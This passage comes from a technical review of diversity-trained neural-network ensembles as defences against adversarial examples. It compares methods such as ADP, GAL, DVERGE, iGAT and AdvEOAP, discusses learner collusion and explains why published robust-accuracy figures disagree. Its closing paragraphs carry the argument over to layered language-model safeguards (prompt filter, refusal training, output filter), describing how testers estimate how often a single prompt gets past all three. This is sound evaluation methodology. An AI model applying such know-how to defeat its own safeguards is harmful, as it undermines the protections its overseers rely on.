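| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

They call the cause learner collusion. Members can raise their diversity on the training data by shifting their outputs in opposite directions, like the pair 11 and −9 above, without changing the combined output. The joint objective doesn't penalise these shifts, and they may not cancel on new inputs.

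To look for this effect, Jeffares and colleagues trained regression ensembles on four tabular datasets with weights λ from 0 to 1. Diversity on the test data stayed fairly low for most weights and rose steeply as λ approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. They then removed each member's constant offset, the average amount by which its outputs lay above or below the ensemble's. This typically eliminated about half of the diversity at λ = 1. Finally, they dropped a random share of the members at test time. This made little difference at lower weights, but near λ = 1 the error rose sharply because the dropped members no longer cancelled out the errors of the rest.

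These tests are good evidence that the members offset one another, but they explain the poor test results less well. Removing the constant offsets leaves the combined output unchanged, so the half of the diversity they account for can't have increased the ensemble's loss. The harm must come from offsets that vary with the input and cancel only on training data, or from other effects of joint training. Large offsets are risky because they leave a larger error when they don't fully cancel. If two members are off by 4.2 and −4 on a new input, the ensemble is off by 0.1, compared with 0.01 if they are off by 0.42 and −0.4. The extra diversity hardly affected the ensemble's test error on one of the four datasets, so large offsets aren't always harmful.

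In six repetitions of classification experiments on the CIFAR datasets, Jeffares and colleagues found a considerably larger gap between test loss and training loss under joint training, which suggests more overfitting. Yao and colleagues link overfitting to a loss of diversity, but the jointly trained ensembles were both overfitted and highly diverse.

The ImageNet results also limit Abe and colleagues' explanation. SqueezeNet makes many mistakes that disagreement might correct, yet it lost the most accuracy under joint training. Abe and colleagues' three ResNet 18 networks lost 1.3 points at λ = 0.9, while Jeffares and colleagues' five lost 5.4 points at λ = 1. The set-ups differ, but the strength of the reward, λ, probably accounts for part of the difference, because Jeffares and colleagues found that collusion typically appears only as λ approaches 1. They suggest a smaller λ may work,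 although their own first attempt to prevent collusion failed.

Collusion would be especially harmful to a defence that picks one member at random for each prediction, because each member then has to predict well on its own.

### Better networks that disagree less

An ensemble can also become less diverse because its members improve. For squared loss and independently trained members of the same kind, the expected diversity is (1 − 1/m) times the members' variance. Subtracting this from the bias and variance gives

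expected ensemble loss = noise + bias + variance/m.

If the variance of ten members falls from 0.04 to 0.01, their expected diversity falls from 0.036 to 0.009. The lower variance also reduces the ensemble's loss by 0.003, so diversity and loss fall together even though the lower diversity doesn't cause the lower loss.

The MNIST comparison by Wood and colleagues, in which large networks outperformed small, more diverse ones, fits this pattern. Each network had a single hidden layer and trained for 50 epochs on its own random resample of the data, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times to estimate bias and variance. The large networks had lower variance, which limited their diversity but also left less error for averaging to remove. As members were added to ensembles of large networks, diversity and the ensemble's advantage over its average member still rose together (r² of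 about 0.992). Diversity therefore tracked the benefit of adding members within each network size, but it was a poor guide to choosing the size.

Abe and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each combining four networks of similar quality and usually different architectures, and compared them with ensembles of a single architecture. When the members were equally good, the mixed ensembles were slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. The same was true on images from shifted distributions, such as photographs with added noise or blur.

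They also varied the width of simple classifiers on MNIST. The ensemble improved steadily with width, but diversity on test data rose only until the classifiers were wide enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fell. This is the closest match to the first half of Yao and colleagues' claim, since a closer fit eventually came with less diversity on test data. But overfitting wasn't the reason, because the test loss kept falling. Abe and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in diversity when they made residual networks wider or deeper.

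### What an attack adds

These experiments measured performance on clean or naturally shifted inputs. According to Abe and colleagues, a diversity reward mainly harms predictions that are already correct and confident, and an attack leaves fewer of those. Under attack, even a large network may therefore behave more like the small ones that benefited from the reward. This could change late in adversarial training, when the network fits its perturbed training inputs and has little to gain from disagreement between members. Abe and colleagues also studied only diversity in the outputs, not defences that act on the members' gradients.

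Gradients create another opportunity for collusion. If one replaces each loss in the objective with the adversarial loss, λ = 0 means adversarial training of each member separately and λ = 1 means attacking and training the ensemble as one model. Consider two members with a single input,

f₁(x) = 1 + c(x − 1) and f₂(x) = 1 − c(x − 1),

at x = 1 with label 1. Their mean is always 1, so the ensemble's adversarial loss is zero, while each member's is (cε)². For ε = 0.1, the gap between the two is 0.01 if c = 1 and 100 if c = 100. The members agree exactly on the clean input, so the whole gap is gradient diversity.

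Joint training does not favor the flatter pair, and a weight above 1 rewards steeper pairs without limit. The steeper pair is also more fragile, since a 2% mismatch between the slopes would leave the ensemble with a slope of 1 if c = 100, but only 0.01 if c = 1. The angle between the members' output gradients doesn't reveal this problem, because the gradients point in exactly opposite directions whatever the value of c. TRS addresses it more directly by penalizing the length of each member's gradient.

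## What tests of diversity-trained ensembles have found

Several training methods reward the members of an ensemble for differing from one another. With most of the early methods, the ensembles looked far more robust in their first tests than in later ones. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation region. An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and later attacks lowered that limit to zero for some of these ensembles.

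*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already given reasons for doubt. It tested three combinations of weak defences: a scheme that simplifies the input in several ways, an ensemble of specialised classifiers, and a set of attack detectors. Attacks designed for each combination defeated it with small perturbations, and the combinations weren't significantly harder to beat than their separate parts. However, nobody had trained those parts together to fail in different ways, as later methods do.

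### ADP: disagreement about the wrong classes

ADP stands for adaptive diversity promoting. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted the members to disagree without making them less accurate. They therefore rewarded disagreement only about the wrong classes. ADP minimises

sum of the members' cross-entropy losses − α · H − β · ln D.

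H is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities, which is high when the ensemble spreads its probability over many classes. Each member's probabilities for the wrong classes form a vector, which is scaled to length 1, and D is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members, D equals sin²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if both members spread probability over the wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they assign it to entirely different wrong classes.

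The term in D has no effect on the best solution unless H is also present. Without H, each member does best by giving the true class a probability of 1, which leaves nothing to distribute among the wrong classes. With H, members that could fit any function would all give the true class the same probability p, where

1/p = (α/m) · ln(p(L − 1)/(1 − p))

for m members and L classes. In the main experiments, with three members, ten classes and α = 2, this gives p ≈ 0.59. Each member would spread the other 0.41 over three wrong classes of its own, so the ensemble would give every wrong class about 0.05. The members wouldn't disagree about the true class at all, but their cross-entropy would be at least 0.53, because the entropy term discourages confident predictions.

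Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights on diversity. This is one of the few experiments that show how both clean and robust accuracy change with this weight. They measured robust accuracy using a ten-step PGD attack under the max norm.

| Weights | Average member, clean | Ensemble, clean | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 | 91.5% | 93.2% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
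| α = 2, β = 0 | 90.9% | 93.3% | 43.2% | 26.8% |
| α = 2, β = 0.5 | 90.5% | 93.4% | 48.4% | 30.4% |

With each step down the table, the members became slightly less accurate on clean images and the ensemble slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the full method lowered the average member's accuracy by about four points and raised the ensemble's by half a point. Members can therefore underfit somewhat without harming the ensemble, at least when they disagree mainly about wrong classes. Pang and colleagues didn't report weights large enough to make the ensemble worse, so the table doesn't show where the benefit ends.

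The entropy term alone produced about 80% of the gain at ε = 0.01 and 85% at ε = 0.02. Pang and colleagues compare its effect to that of label smoothing, a common technique that trains networks to make less confident predictions. They also found that the entropy term made the members considerably more diverse even with β = 0, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from diversity rather than lower confidence.

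A test with five networks instead of three weakens the case further. At ε = 0.01, the ordinarily trained ensemble rose from 23.4% to 37.4% while the ADP ensemble fell from 48.4% to 44.2%, so ADP's advantage shrank from 25 points to about 7. ADP may have done worse because five members can't divide nine wrong classes evenly, but that doesn't explain why the ordinary ensemble improved so much.

ADP also helped less when combined with adversarial training. Against PGD at ε = 0.02, adding ADP raised an adversarially trained ensemble's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2%. Without adversarial training, ADP had appeared to add almost 24 points at the same radius.

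Later attacks removed most of the apparent robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ADP "was not robust". They then chose a second ensemble defence to see whether it would do better. Each member of this ensemble learns a different random split of the classes into two groups, and the members' combined answers identify the class. Its developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a max-norm radius of 0.5.

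Such a figure can't be right. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that radius can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and with ten equally common classes, no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues took the figure as a sign of gradient masking, where the defence stops gradient-based attacks from finding harmful perturbations that still exist.

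*MORA* (2022) introduced an attack for ensembles that adjusts the weight of each member's gradient as it searches. The attack reduced most of the ensemble defences tested to an accuracy at or near 0%, at a radius of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Pang and colleagues had measured 30.4% accuracy for ADP at the 0.02 radius.

The attack could fool ensembles that average their members' logits even when most members still gave the correct class, because one very confident member can outweigh the others. A perturbation therefore doesn't have to transfer to every member, and making transfer between members harder protects these ensembles less than one might expect.

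### GAL: protection against transferred perturbations

GAL, the gradient alignment loss, makes a more limited claim. Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* as a defence against attackers who don't have the ensemble and must use surrogates. Training minimises

average member loss + λ · ln Σ exp(cos θ_ij),

where θ_ij is the angle between the loss gradients of members i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. The logarithm of the sum approximates the largest cosine, so training works hardest on the most similar pair. The networks use leaky ReLU units instead of ordinary ones. Ordinary ReLU units would make many gradient entries zero and leave training with too little information to change the angles.

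Kariyappa and Qureshi attacked ensembles of five networks with perturbations made against a separately trained ensemble of the same architecture. They also tested ensemble adversarial training, which trains the members on images perturbed to fool a fixed, pretrained network. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the lowest accuracy under any of five transferred attacks at a radius of 0.03. The mixed ensemble contained four architectures.

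| Training | ResNet-20, clean | ResNet-20, attacked | Mixed, clean | Mixed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 89.7% | 10.6% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 87.4% | 66.9% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 86.4% | 69.2% |

GAL made the ensembles much more robust to transferred perturbations but lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points for ResNet-20 and 1.5 points for the mixed ensemble. Ensemble adversarial training protected both ensembles better than GAL did, and for ResNet-20 it also reduced clean accuracy less.

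The last two rows compare a defence that already works with and without GAL. Adding GAL raised ResNet-20's accuracy by 5.4 points under attack and lowered it by 3.2 on clean images. For the mixed ensemble, the gain was 2.3 points and the loss 1.0. Kariyappa and Qureshi expect a larger λ to increase robustness and lower clean accuracy, but they report results only for λ = 0.5, which they found to be a good compromise.

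When the perturbation radius was tripled, the ResNet-20 ensemble trained with GAL was only 11.7% accurate under the strongest transferred attack. The attacker in these tests also used surrogates that weren't trained for diversity. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test whether perturbations made against diversity-trained surrogates would transfer better, leaving that to future work.

The ensemble offers almost no protection against an attacker who has access to it. Guo and colleagues retrained GAL with eight ResNet-20 networks, using the same dataset and radius, and ten steps of PGD reduced accuracy to below 0.01%. The two results are consistent, because this attacker follows the ensemble's own gradient and doesn't depend on transfer.

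An ensemble may also be vulnerable to perturbations transferred from an outside model even when few transfer between its members. Pang and colleagues found that perturbations made against one member of an ADP ensemble fooled the other members less often than in an ordinary ensemble. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) argues that ADP should therefore resist black-box attacks too, which the original ADP paper hadn't tested. That inference is plausible but not certain, because an outside surrogate may share weaknesses with all the members.

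### DVERGE and iGAT: training on perturbed inputs

Later methods made more use of perturbed training inputs. DVERGE (2020) has ensemble members exchange perturbed examples during training so that each learns to resist the others' weaknesses. TRS (2021) combines GAL's idea with a smoothness penalty. DRT (2022) was designed for certified robustness, so its results aren't directly comparable with accuracy under a particular attack.

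iGAT, the 2023 method of Deng and Mu, starts from an ensemble trained with another method and trains it further. It adds two terms to the existing loss:

- The first is the members' cross-entropy on inputs perturbed to fool the whole ensemble. Each such input goes to one member, usually one that already gives its true class a high probability. With eight members, the best member on an input receives it half of the time, the second best a quarter of the time, and the worst 0.4% of the time.
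- The second applies only when the ensemble is wrong. It penalises the highest probability that any member gives to any class. Deng and Mu intend this to restrain the most confidently mistaken member, but their formula also includes the true class, so it can penalise a member for being confidently right.

Deng and Mu tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. SignHunter is a black-box attack, limited here to 500 queries. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, most of them white-box. The ensembles average their members' probabilities in the first four columns and take the highest member probability for each class in the last.

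| Method | Clean | SignHunter | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.2% | 39.2% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| GAL | 80.9% | 54.9% | 41.7% | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| ADP | 82.1% | 52.9% | 39.6% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 57.3% | 41.4% | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| iGAT on ADP | 85.0% | 58.9% | 46.3% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| iGAT on DVERGE | 85.5% | 57.8% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 35.7% |

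iGAT improved ADP by almost five points under AutoAttack and DVERGE by only 0.3. On CIFAR-100, it raised DVERGE from 17.3% to 18.6% but lowered another ensemble, trained with a method called CLDL, from 15.5% to 14.4%. The improvement of "up to 17%" that Deng and Mu advertise is relative: it refers to the rise from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD, which is less than seven percentage points.

All of these ensembles had at least 39% accuracy under SignHunter, including TRS, which had only 9.1% under AutoAttack. SoE, an ensemble in which the most confident member makes each prediction, had the highest accuracy in the table under SignHunter, at 59.7%, but only 32.7% under AutoAttack. A test limited to a few hundred queries can therefore rank defences quite differently from one with full access to the model.

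Switching GAL's combiner from the average to the highest probability hardly changed its clean accuracy but cut its accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.8% to 9.3%. With the highest-probability combiner, one member that assigns a very high probability to a wrong class can decide the prediction. DVERGE lost only four points from the same switch, perhaps because its training makes each member resist perturbations made against the others.

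Deng and Mu also varied the rule that assigns perturbed inputs to members. With iGAT applied to ADP, the usual rule, which favours the members that already handle an input well, gave 85.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% under PGD attack. Random assignment gave 83.1% and 42.6%, and favouring the members that did worst on an input gave 82.5% and 41.3%. The usual rule therefore gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. It encourages members to specialise without directly rewarding disagreement.

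### AdvEOAP: orthogonal predictions on perturbed inputs

In 2025, Guo and colleagues published AdvEOAP, which applies the idea behind ADP to perturbed inputs. It attacks each member separately and trains every member on all the resulting inputs. On those inputs, it also rewards the ensemble when the members' probabilities for the wrong classes point in different directions and their average is spread evenly over the wrong classes. Guo and colleagues chose this reward because it raises both the gradient diversity and the cross diversity in their decomposition for cross-entropy.

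An example with four classes and three members shows the intended effect. Suppose an attack makes every member give the true class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6, with a different wrong class for each member. All three members are wrong, but the averaged probabilities are 0.4 for the true class and 0.2 for each wrong one, so the ensemble is right. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Guo and colleagues confirmed that the reward led attacks to push the members towards a larger number of classes.

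The table compares the accuracy of AdvEOAP and retrained versions of earlier methods on CIFAR-10, for eight ResNet-20 networks at a radius of 0.03. FGSM is a weak attack that takes a single gradient step.

| Method | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 28.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| iGAT on ADP | 20.0% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
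| TRS | 39.4% | 37.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| ADP with adversarial training | 55.5% | 46.6% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| AdvEOAP | 55.7% | 52.9% | 48.3% | 47.9% |

Under an attack with a single gradient step, plain ADP would look partly robust, and AdvEOAP and adversarially trained ADP would look almost equally robust. Under the stronger attacks, plain ADP's accuracy falls to zero and the other two differ by more than five points. On MNIST at a radius of 0.2, DVERGE's accuracy was 74.9% under FGSM, 37.5% under ten steps of PGD, 5.8% under forty steps and 0% under AutoAttack.

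Guo and colleagues also tried attacks meant for defences that hide or randomise their gradients. AdvEOAP's lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 in these tests was 42.0%, below its accuracy under AutoAttack. One of the attacks uses random rotations of up to 30 degrees, and rotated images can be harder to classify even without an attack, so this figure may not be comparable with the others.

### Why the published comparisons disagree

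The tests by Deng and Mu and by Guo and colleagues gave very different AutoAttack results, even though they used the same dataset, architecture, number of members and final attack, and almost the same radius.

| Method | Deng and Mu | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GAL | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 35.5% | 0.0% without adversarial training, 42.2% with it |
| TRS | 9.1% | 32.6% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 1.7% |
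| iGAT on ADP | 40.4% | 12.1% |

The slightly larger radius that Deng and Mu used can't explain the difference, because it should make their results lower and most of them are much higher. Random variation is also unlikely to explain it. When Guo and colleagues evaluated each method over 50 runs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually varied by less than two points.

The ensembles themselves probably differed. ADP had a clean accuracy of 93.4% in the original paper but only 82.1% in Deng and Mu's tests. A drop of that size is typical of adversarial training, and Guo and colleagues describe iGAT as an addition to the adversarially trained version of ADP. Deng and Mu's ensembles for GAL and DVERGE may have included adversarial training too, which would explain their high results. If so, readers can't tell from a method's name which defence was tested. The difference matters because adding adversarial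 training to ADP can raise its robust accuracy from 0% to 42%.

The disagreement about iGAT remains unresolved. It improved ADP in Deng and Mu's tests, but in Guo and colleagues' tests it did 30 points worse than the adversarially trained ADP it was supposed to improve. Even FGSM, the simplest attack, reduced the retrained ensemble's accuracy to 20%, which suggests that the two groups trained it differently. Guo and colleagues don't report clean accuracies, which might have shown whether the training had gone wrong. Deng and Mu have released their trained models, so running AutoAttack on those at a radius of 0.03 would be a better check than training new ones.

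TRS, by contrast, did much better when Guo and colleagues retrained it. A ranking of these methods based on either paper alone would be unreliable.

### What the diversity term adds to adversarial training

In the most informative experiment, Guo and colleagues trained AdvEOAP with and without its diversity term and attacked both versions with an automatically tuned form of PGD from AutoAttack. Without the term, the method adversarially trains each member separately.

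| Dataset | Radius | Without the diversity term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 50.8% | 52.0% |

The term, which rewards diversity on perturbed inputs, added about one point on each dataset compared with an ensemble of independently trained robust networks. This small improvement is larger than the variation between runs. The term also added little training time, since a pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 125.5 seconds with it and 123.8 without it. Whether the improvement holds under the full AutoAttack is unknown, because Guo and colleagues report results for the version without the term only under the tuned PGD attack.

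Under the same attack, ADP with adversarial training scored 44.2% on CIFAR-10 and TRS scored 36.7%. Eight networks trained adversarially with no reward for diversity therefore did better than every earlier diversity method in the comparison. AdvEOAP beat adversarially trained ADP by almost eight points, but only 1.2 of those points came from its own diversity term.

If the training was otherwise the same, ADP's reward made the adversarially trained ensemble worse by more than six points. Pang and colleagues, however, found a gain of 3.4 points against PGD. They used three members, a smaller radius in the test, and training batches that were half clean images, so each result could be right for its own set-up. ADP's entropy term may do more harm in adversarial training because the attack has already lowered the probability of the true class, but neither paper tests this.

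None of these experiments varies the diversity weight over a wide range and reports clean accuracy, member accuracy and accuracy under a strong attack at each value. ADP's three settings come closest, but the attack was weak. GAL was tested at one setting, with and without another defence, and AdvEOAP at two settings, with no clean accuracies reported. The available results are consistent with a small diversity weight being useful and a larger one being harmful, but they don't show at what value the weight becomes harmful.

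### Comparison with one large network

An ensemble of eight networks takes about eight times as much computation to train and run as one of its members. A fair comparison would therefore be with a single adversarially trained network that uses as much computation as the whole ensemble. The tests above compared only ensembles, so they don't show whether eight small networks are better than one larger one.

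Leading defences on CIFAR-10 were already much more robust than the ensembles in these tests. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists defences from 2019 to 2022 with robust accuracies of up to about 66% and clean accuracies of roughly 85% to 91%. AdvEOAP, published three years later, reached 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The models differ in size and training data, so that 18-point gap doesn't measure the effect of using an ensemble. Most of the leading defences are single networks with tens of millions of parameters, while eight ResNet-20 networks have about two million in total. Several of the leading defences also trained on additional or artificially generated images. Adversarial training needs much more capacity than ordinary training, so small networks may be a poor choice for a robust ensemble, however diverse they are. An ensemble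 of large, adversarially trained networks might do better than one of them alone, but none of these experiments includes such an ensemble.

The reported accuracy of the leading defences has also fallen less under further attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) attacked top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences with progressively larger collections of attacks. The biggest drop below the AutoAttack result was 0.99 percentage points. This makes a collapse like that of ADP or GAL less likely, but it doesn't prove that the remaining accuracy would survive stronger attacks.

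### When each member faces its own attack

Testers can attack the whole ensemble or attack each member separately. Separate attacks are easier to run and show how fragile each member is. But they make each member fail on a different perturbed input, so a diversity score calculated from those failures doesn't measure disagreement on a common input.

Suppose an attacker can fool each of three ensemble members on every image, but never two of them with the same perturbation. If the attacker perturbs each image separately for each member, all three fail on every image. Because their failures coincide, the diversity measure that Ortega and colleagues use for majority votes is zero. If all three members receive the same perturbed image, at most one fails. When one does, the diversity is (1/3) · (2/3) ≈ 0.22, and the majority vote is still correct.

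The score can also be too high. If an attacker can fool two of four members, again only with different perturbations, attacking each member separately gives a failure share of 1/2 and a diversity of 0.25. A shared perturbation that fools one of the two gives a share of 1/4 and a diversity of about 0.19.

With separate attacks, the score measures whether the same images are vulnerable for different members. This is still relevant to joint failure, because a majority vote is safe on any image where most members can't be fooled at all. Ortega and colleagues' limit of 4E[e²] therefore still holds for the vote if e is the share of members that separate attacks can fool. But in the three-member example, this limit is 4 even though the vote never fails. Counting failures at a shared perturbation that fools one member would give 4/9.

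AdvEOAP's training term has the same limitation. It compares the members' predictions at inputs perturbed separately for each member, so it can reward members for being pushed towards different classes at different points, but it doesn't directly reward disagreement at the single perturbation an attacker would use against the ensemble. AutoAttack and MORA do search for such a perturbation, so their results are better evidence of robustness than the value of the diversity term.

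Layered safeguards around a language model raise the same measurement problem. A developer might combine a filter on the user's prompt, a model trained to refuse harmful requests and a filter on the answer. An attack succeeds only if one prompt gets past all three. If testers write a separate prompt to defeat each layer, they may find that every layer fails on the same 80% of harmful requests. The share of requests on which one prompt can defeat all three may be lower, since a prompt that gets past one layer may not get past another.

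Multiplying the three rates gives 51%, but that estimate would be no more reliable. The true rate could be as high as 80% if prompts that defeat one layer also tend to defeat the others, and it could be zero if they never do. Testers can measure it only by optimising one prompt against all the layers together and counting how often it succeeds.
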